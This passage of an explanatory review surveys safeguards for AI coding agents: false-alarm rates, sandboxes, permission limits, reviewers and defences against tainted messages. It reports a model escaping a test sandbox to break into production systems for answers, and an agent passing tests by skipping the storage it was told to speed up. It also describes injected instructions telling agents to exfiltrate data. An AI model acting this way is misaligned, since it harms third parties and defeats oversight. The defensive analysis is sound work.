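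The written requirement is also a poor guide to security. Suppose a task says only that a function should open whichever file the user names. If a reviewer rejects the function because a user could name a private file, a test of correctness counts this as an error, since the reviewer has added a requirement. But a security reviewer should raise that objection. The rates in the table therefore don't indicate how often a Safeguard agent would raise false alarms.

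Jin and Chen's remedy runs both the original program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix either behaves identically or fails, the system overrules the model's rejection of the original. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the system falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

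Averaged across the five models, wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16%, while acceptance of buggy programs rose only from 3.7% to 4.6%. But the benchmark's tests also determine which programs count as correct, so the filter had nearly the same information that was used to judge correctness. A project with few reliable tests would probably gain much less.

### Running the code to check a security warning

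Models can flag safe code as vulnerable almost as often as they flag vulnerable code. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 140 vulnerable and 140 safe pieces of code. When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 121 of the vulnerable pieces and 116 of the safe ones. Its F1 score was 0.64, slightly worse than the 0.67 it would have got by flagging everything. Microsoft Research's *BlueCodeAgent* page suggests that models flag too much because confirming that code has no vulnerability is harder than spotting a possible one.

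BlueCodeAgent adds two steps. It finds the three most similar examples in a library of safe and unsafe code and summarises them as rules for the model. If the model then flags a vulnerability, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a program that tries to trigger it. The system runs that program in a sandbox and gives the result to the model, which then makes its final decision.

| Method | GPT-4o, vulnerable code flagged | GPT-4o, safe code flagged | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, vulnerable code flagged | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safe code flagged |
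|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 121 | 116 | 116 | 54 |
| Running the code | 112 | 97 | 111 | 42 |
| Rules | 129 | 120 | 123 | 62 |
| Rules and running the code | 128 | 109 | 119 | 50 |

Guo and colleagues report that running the code without the rules cut false alarms by 19.3% on average but led to 14 more missed vulnerabilities across the two models. Adding the rules eliminated those extra misses but brought back many of the false alarms, so the full system raised only 6% to 7% fewer than asking the models directly.

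The system runs only code that the model has flagged, so running the code can remove an alarm but can't catch a vulnerability that the model missed. If a test fails to trigger a flaw, the test may also have been poor.

Even with both steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 50 of the 140 safe pieces. At that rate, it would raise about 3,500 false alarms in 10,000 pieces of code if 100 of them were vulnerable.

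Running code can still settle a question that more reading cannot. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious vulnerability, even though some of them had been told to look for reasons to reject the finding. A single test showed that the vulnerability didn't exist.

### Filtering a scanner's warnings

An agent can also reduce false alarms from another tool. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) ran Semgrep on 2,740 Java test programs, 1,415 of them vulnerable. A filter agent running on Qwen 3.5 Plus then read each flagged program and decided whether the warning was real.

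| | Semgrep alone | With the filter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs flagged | 1,273 | 1,233 |
| False alarms | 560 | 64 |
| Precision | 69.5% | 95.1% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 87.1% |

The filter removed 496 false alarms but also suppressed 40 real vulnerabilities. The detailed results imply that 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, in which a program stores unchecked user input alongside trusted data. Semgrep had caught 68 of the 83 programs with this flaw, and only 35 of those detections remained after filtering. Ameen and colleagues think this flaw depends more on a program's design and security policy, which the code may not show. A developer could exempt such categories from filtering and keep most of the filter's benefit.

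If the agent's answer was missing or garbled, the system kept every warning in that batch of 15 files. Ameen and colleagues call this failing open, but for the code it amounts to failing closed, because the warnings remain. Between 10 and 15 of about 122 batches failed this way, mostly because of network problems. If false alarms were spread evenly across batches, the failed ones would have contained about 46 to 69 of them, which could account for most of the 64 that remained.

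QASecClaw is described as a multi-agent system, but this experiment mainly tested one scanner and one model. The agent that gathers evidence from running applications had nothing to examine. About half the test programs were vulnerable. If only 100 of 10,000 programs were vulnerable, Semgrep would catch 90 of them and raise about 4,200 false alarms. The filter would keep 87 of the 90 and cut the false alarms to about 480. Precision would rise from 2% to 15%, so most warnings would still be false.

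The filter may also do worse on unfamiliar code. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out false warnings in four datasets they hadn't seen. The best F1 score ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 depending on the dataset. Having models debate, or taking the most common of several answers, mostly didn't help.

### What happens after a false alarm

A Coder that receives a false alarm may rewrite code that already works. This happened when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's solutions in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. In the tests by Lunghi and colleagues, a mistaken security warning from Semgrep also led models to remove a necessary setting. Both results come from benchmarks, and there seems to be no good estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects.

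The Coder may also get stuck in a loop if a Safeguard agent keeps rejecting good code. AG2's notebook and commercial products limit such loops. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Extra rounds of review also added false positives in Song's tests.

Most refusals may cause little disruption when the agent can find another way to do the task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. A reviewer agent checked 720 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. They don't say how many of the seven refusals were mistaken.

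Cloudflare reports that a review by its system costs $1.19 on average and takes a median of 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Each proposed change gets 2.7 reviews on average, which comes to about $3.25. That total includes useful reviews as well as wasted ones, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many repeat reviews followed a false alarm.

The effect on human attention is harder to measure but probably larger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. It then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

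The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. The prompts also came from fixed permission rules rather than from a checker that had found something suspicious. But most were for safe commands, so they were much like false alarms to the person reading them.

Some people respond by turning the protection off. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

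False alarms can also use up the time of people outside the company. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, curl permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. None of these studies measured whether false alarms from Reviewer agents made developers miss real vulnerabilities later.

### Where to set the threshold

A checker should block a change when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of blocking it. Let p be the probability that the change is unsafe, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the change costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)F, so the checker should block when

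pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If a false alarm takes $20 of an engineer's time and a malicious change would cost the company $200,000, the company should block any change with more than a 0.01% chance of being malicious. In the earlier example, where 11% of flags were right, the 81 false alarms would cost $1,620 and the 10 catches would save $2 million. For a flaw that would cost $100 to fix later, the threshold would be 17%, so flags that are right 11% of the time wouldn't be worth raising.

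The formula can also show how harmful a false alarm would have to be, relative to a missed vulnerability, to justify an existing threshold. The reviewers in the Airbnb study had to omit findings with a confidence below 0.7. If those scores were accurate probabilities, the rule would make sense only when a false alarm did more than twice as much harm as a missed vulnerability. Models' confidence scores are often inaccurate, so a team should check how often findings at each score turn out to be real.

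Hagag and colleagues' monitor offers a choice between two thresholds. The more sensitive setting interrupted 28% of harmless tasks instead of none, but cut a compromised agent's success rate by 18 percentage points. If one task in 1,000 involved an attack, the sensitive setting would be worth using if a successful attack did more than about 1,550 times as much harm as an interruption. An interruption usually required only another attempt, so the theft of a customer database would easily do enough harm to justify the sensitive setting.

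F includes the time people spend checking findings, and it can grow as false alarms accumulate, because an engineer who has seen a hundred in a week may ignore the next real one. Trębacz and colleagues therefore favour precision in the reviewer that OpenAI's developers use, but accept many more false alarms from automated checks during model training, where no person has to read them. They also found that giving the reviewer more time to reason mostly reduced false alarms. This is better than reducing them by moving the threshold, because it needn't cause more misses.

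A company can also set a low threshold for investigating code and a higher one for raising an alarm. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes how Datadog added a second stage to its malicious code detector. A cheap model reads every change, and a stronger agent investigates only those that look suspicious, for example by checking the contributor's history. On 690 test changes, false alarms fell from 17 to zero. Datadog estimates that checking a median-sized software package costs an average of 2.5 cents, compared with about 19 cents if every package went through both stages.

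The second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage lets through. Datadog's cheap first-stage model sometimes accepted web addresses that imitated the company's own, so the engineers made it stricter and gave it a list of known imitations.

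## What should the checking agent see and decide, and what should be enforced outside it?

A checking agent should make the judgements that require understanding, such as whether a program does what the user asked or has any good reason to open a certain file. Ordinary software should limit what the program can access, because those limits hold even when the agent is wrong. The agent's approval should let a program run within those limits, but never widen them.

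The checking agent needs to see the exact code that will run, the user's request and the identity of whoever will receive the output. It doesn't need passwords or real customer data, which it could leak, or the Writer's arguments for its code, which could mislead it.

### A role in a prompt and a role in software

A prompt can tell a Reviewer to read code without changing it, but a Reviewer with a file-editing tool can still change the code if the model doesn't follow the prompt. If software withholds the tool, the Reviewer can't change the code even if it follows an attacker's instructions.

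*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) uses both methods. Its software assigns each agent a permission level and refuses to install an agent whose permissions are wrong. A reviewing agent can read and search files but has no shell for running arbitrary commands. The version-control agent does have a shell, and only its prompt forbids it to touch Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. An attacker who got that agent to ignore its prompt could plant a script for Git to run.

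The principle behind enforced roles dates back to at least 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program should have only the privileges it needs, and that the default should be no access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents usually reverse this default, because they inherit access to the user's files, credentials and network connection on installation. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends deriving permissions from each task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also rewrite the release pipeline.

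### What each limit still protects

Suppose a Safeguard agent approves a harmful program. The table shows what six enforced measures still protect.

| Measure | What it still protects | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and programs outside the sandbox | Harm to customers who later use the software |
| No network access by default | Data that the program tries to send out | Data in the program's answer |
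| Read-only Reviewer | The code, if hidden instructions take over the Reviewer | A wrong approval |
| No credentials for the Coder | Accounts and databases that need a login | Misuse of data the program already has |
| Gate that fails closed | Everything, when the checker crashes or gives an unclear answer | A clear but wrong SAFE |
| Running only the approved version | Against anyone who swaps the code after approval | Flaws in the approved version |

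Sandboxes can fail too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses two sets of breaches that came to light in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox's gateway for downloading software packages. It reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Claude models reached real systems at three organisations in three of 141,006 test runs because a partner's test environment was misconfigured. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking outgoing connections and access to production credentials would have contained the breaches.

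Cutting off the network is harder when a program needs outside packages. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that solves this by splitting the job into three stages. The first stage can use the network but can read only the public list of packages to download. The second stage combines the packages with the company's private code and has no network access. The third stage runs the result, also offline, and can write only to a fresh folder. No stage can both read the private code and send it out. Building a program can itself run code, so the second stage needs a sandbox as much as the third.

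Limiting what an agent may do doesn't keep a credential secret if the agent can read it. Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent with access to a key can copy the key into a file it has permission to publish. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that one copied into a log soon stops working.

Their reviewer has no tools and must answer "safe" or "wild". A reply without a verdict counts as "wild", and so does a failure to reach the reviewer. AG2's notebook, by contrast, treated an unclear reply as approval. After a "wild" verdict, the agent that proposed the action can choose a safer method, withdraw the action or defend it. If the two still disagree after another round, a person decides. If no one is available, the system refuses the action by default.

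Software can make sure it runs only the approved version of a file by checking its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. In *L3M*, a person approves a file of build instructions, and the system stores a hash of that file and the scripts it calls. If anyone edits them, the hash no longer matches, and the system refuses to run them until a person approves them again. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks hashes whenever one agent hands work to another and limits the Reviewer to read-only tools. The paper's tests covered how well the system assigns work and how fast it runs, but not whether the hash checks and tool limits stop attacks.

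### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much their limits hindered Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The model attempted each task three times.

| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a shell, reviewer's objections overruled in a deadlock | 40.5% |
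| L3M with a shell, reviewer's objections upheld in a deadlock | 43.2% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

Without a shell, the agent had only tools that were reversible or limited in advance, and it solved about a third fewer tasks. Keeping the shell and reviewing each command had no significant effect on success, but added roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt. A cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the reviewing. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands ended in a deadlock that a person would need to resolve.

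The safety limits account for only part of the gap between L3M and Claude Code, because Eisenach and colleagues hadn't tuned their system. The experiment also included no attacks, so it didn't measure how much harm the limits prevent. The case for the limits rests on mathematical proofs about individual checks, such as a proof that an agent can't give a helper more authority than the agent itself has. Eisenach and colleagues describe their reviewer as "defence in depth, not a boundary".

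### Keeping information but not authority

Blocking a bad program leaves the user with nothing, so a system also needs a safe way to try again. This is difficult when the harmful instruction arrived in a message that the Coder needs. Suppose a planner agent sends the Coder instructions for calling a shipping service, and an attacker adds a line telling the Coder to send the results to an outside address. The Coder can't write the program if the system deletes the message, but if the message stays, the next program may also try to send the results to that address.

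Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, published a design for this problem in September. A message between agents may supply information, but it can't authorise anything. The system works in four steps:

1. It lists the effects the program may have, such as reading one file or contacting one address. The list comes from the user's task, the company's trusted records and its policy, never from another agent's message.
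2. The Coder reads the message and writes a program.
3. Software outside the models works out which effects the program would have. It releases the program only if the program passes its functional tests and every effect is on the list. An effect that the software can't identify counts as forbidden.
4. If the program fails this check, the system discards both the program and the message. It looks up the message's factual claims in the trusted records and keeps only the recorded values. The Coder then starts again from the task and those values, and the new program faces the same check.

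The system releases a program only if every effect that the software detects is permitted. If the software detects every effect the program can have, a released program is guaranteed to have only permitted effects. If the software misses even one, the guarantee no longer holds, because the missed effect might not be permitted.

Xu and colleagues tested three small models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with up to two attempts per problem. The table covers two of these models, in teams where the Coder received one message. It shows how often an attacked task ended with a working program that had no unauthorised effects.

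| Model and benchmark | Retry with the tainted message | Retry from the task alone | Their design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, HumanEval | 0.6% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MBPP | 0.0% | 66.4% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 0.0% | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MBPP | 0.4% | 25.2% | 34.4% |

Retrying with the tainted message almost never produced a safe, working program. For the two Qwen models, starting again from the task alone beat the full design by 1.8 to 3.4 points, because these tasks didn't depend on the planner's message.

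The design was more useful when the message contained a detail missing from the task. In those cases, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 63.0% of attacked tasks, compared with 18.5% when the system deleted the message. Mistral-7B improved less, from 14.5% to 20.5%. In these tests, the trusted records always contained the missing detail. A company whose records lack it would still have to choose between blocking the program and trusting the message.

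In a separate test, the effect checker detected all 5,000 attacks and flagged none of 500 harmless programs, while a keyword search detected only 40 of the attacks. Xu and colleagues claim this result only for the kinds of effect their checker knows. In two of the main test's conditions, both with Mistral-7B, one program in 500 was released with an unauthorised effect, so the checker presumably missed something.

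On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data agents read, none of 2,240 attacks succeeded against the design. It completed 88 of 120 harmless tasks safely. The undefended agent did so on only nine, which suggests that the baseline barely worked, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much the defence reduces usefulness.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* warns that researchers haven't tested such designs in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands. A list of permitted effects also can't catch most accidental vulnerabilities. For example, a program allowed to read the orders database may still let a visitor read someone else's orders.

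### Replacing messages with structured records

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) removes free-form messages between agents. Its agents share only two kinds of record, which are findings about particular pieces of code and statements of how a module's functions should behave towards the rest of the program. The surrounding software delivers each finding to agents that open the matching code, and it rejects a module that visibly breaks its stated interface.

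The new protocol was meant mainly to improve teamwork. Compared with a team that exchanged ordinary messages, it raised the average test pass rate by 28.2% and cut the time by 16.5%. It used 46% more tokens than a single agent.

Xue and colleagues also tested 20 attacks in which a compromised agent tried to pass a malicious instruction to its teammates. With ordinary messages, the instruction reached another agent in 19 cases, and an agent acted on it in eight. With the new protocol, both numbers fell to zero. This follows directly from the design, which gave the compromised agent no way to send a message.

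Xue and colleagues warn that the protocol does not defend against instructions in the records or in shared code. An attacker could write an instruction as a finding, and the software might deliver it to exactly the agents working on the relevant code. Xue and colleagues didn't test this attack.

### AG2's policy-guided safeguards

AG2's *Safeguards* let a developer write one policy for the whole team of agents. Each rule names a sender, a recipient, a way to detect forbidden content and the action to take when it is found. The rules can cover messages between agents, as well as what agents exchange with tools, users and the language model. These are several of the leak routes that a Safeguard can't see if it reads only code.

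Each rule detects violations with either a text pattern or a language model. When it finds one, it can block the content, mask the sensitive part or let everything through with a warning. In AG2's hospital example, one rule uses a pattern to mask patients' phone numbers before they reach the planner, and another uses a model to block a tool's output because it contains an instruction to send patient data to an outside address.

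A pattern works only if the developer writes it correctly. As printed, the phone pattern in AG2's example would miss every phone number, because its doubled backslashes make it search for literal backslashes. The sample run does mask phone numbers, so it must have used a different version of the pattern. A rule that relies on a model can make the same mistakes as a Safeguard agent. These safeguards belong to AG2 Classic, an older version that AG2 now only maintains.

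AG2 credits the feature to *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025), a research project that offers stricter control. *Maris* makes agents send messages with fixed fields, and an ordinary program checks each message against formal rules. A rule can hide the phone field from one recipient but not another, or forbid texting patients unless an agent has looked up their records within the past hour.

Cui and colleagues tested this on three systems, including OptiGuide, with GPT-4o-mini and 20 tasks per system. The share of attacks that broke the privacy rules fell to 0%, with an average delay of 4.87%. The result doesn't carry over to AG2 rules that rely on a model, which Cui and colleagues criticise for offering no guarantee. Formal rules have gaps too, since a rule that hides the phone field won't hide a phone number that an agent has typed into a notes field.

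### Can agents replace human reviewers?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that agents can replace mandatory human review. It reasons that agents write code faster than people can read it, so human approval becomes a bottleneck and then a formality. Anthropic's finding that testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands supports the claim that approval becomes a formality. Monperrus would let an independent agent approve routine changes and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

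Monperrus answers several objections:

- **Missed flaws.** Several independent reviewers should have to agree, and they should be able to say that they don't know.
- **Shared blind spots.** A model specialised in security should give the security approval.
- **Instructions hidden in code.** No complete defence exists, so companies must treat this as a major threat.
- **Accountability.** Ethical questions belong in the planning of software and in monitoring after release, with people handling the cases that agents flag.

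Monperrus's weakest answer is the one on shared blind spots. A specialised model may find more flaws, but the benchmark scores Monperrus cites don't show whether it finds the ones the Coder's model misses. The models Yang and colleagues tested tended to miss the same flaws. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, but the same model's scores varied widely between Song's repeated runs.

In September, Krentsel and colleagues argued that no amount of review can establish trust by itself. Reviewers who read the same requirements and tests as the Coder inherit the same omissions. In one of their examples, an agent asked to speed up a program that stores data made it six times faster by not storing the data at all. The program still passed every correctness test because the test values were predictable and it could recreate them. A reviewer with the same requirements and tests might have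 approved it too.

They therefore recommend that companies treat agent-written software as possibly compromised, even after approval, by isolating it, giving it few privileges and releasing it in stages. The software first runs on recorded data, then alongside the live system without affecting anyone, then for a small group of users and finally for everyone. Monitoring can stop the release at any stage, and engineers can restore the previous version.

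Both papers present arguments rather than experiments. They agree on more than their titles suggest, since neither Monperrus nor Krentsel and colleagues want people to review every step. A company could let agents approve routine changes, as Monperrus proposes, if it also limits the damage a wrong approval can do. Those limits are hard to do without, given the evidence on missed vulnerabilities. Rollback can restore a broken service, but it can't undo the leak of a customer list.

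### A design for the supply-chain assistant

The coffee company could combine these measures as follows, although nobody has tested this exact combination.

A café manager logs in and asks what would happen without shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2. The Writer receives the question and a description of the data, but no passwords or supplier prices. It writes a new constraint, and ordinary software inserts it into the full program and stores a hash of the resulting program.

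The Safeguard reads that full program, the question, the manager's role and the names of the fields the manager would see. It has no tools. If it replies exactly SAFE, the software checks the hash and runs the program in a sandbox that can connect only to the solver. Otherwise, the program doesn't run. The solver needs the supplier prices to find the cheapest plan, so it runs as a separate service that holds the prices and returns only the fields this manager may see.

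The table adds the company's other software, because a one-off program in a sandbox can't show every danger.

| Danger | Example | Layer that acts first | What remains if the checking agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental vulnerability | A change to the invoice service skips an access check | A Reviewer that can search the whole repository | Database rules that show each café only its own invoices, then staged release |
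| Malicious request | A user asks for a program that encrypts the order files | The Safeguard, if the Writer doesn't refuse | The sandbox, which holds no original files |
| Compromised agent or input | A supplier's delivery note tells the Writer to upload data | Software that reduces the note to fixed fields, such as date and quantity | The sandbox's blocked network connection |
| Information leak | The program asks for supplier prices on a café manager's behalf | The Safeguard, which sees the manager's role | The solver service, which won't return the price field |

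The solver service can also count the constraints it receives. A count of 11 instead of 12 would have shown that AG2's notebook never applied the shipping ban.

None of these layers would stop a café manager from learning something about a supplier's prices by comparing permitted totals. The company could limit the number of comparisons or round the totals it gives managers, but either would make the assistant less useful for legitimate questions.
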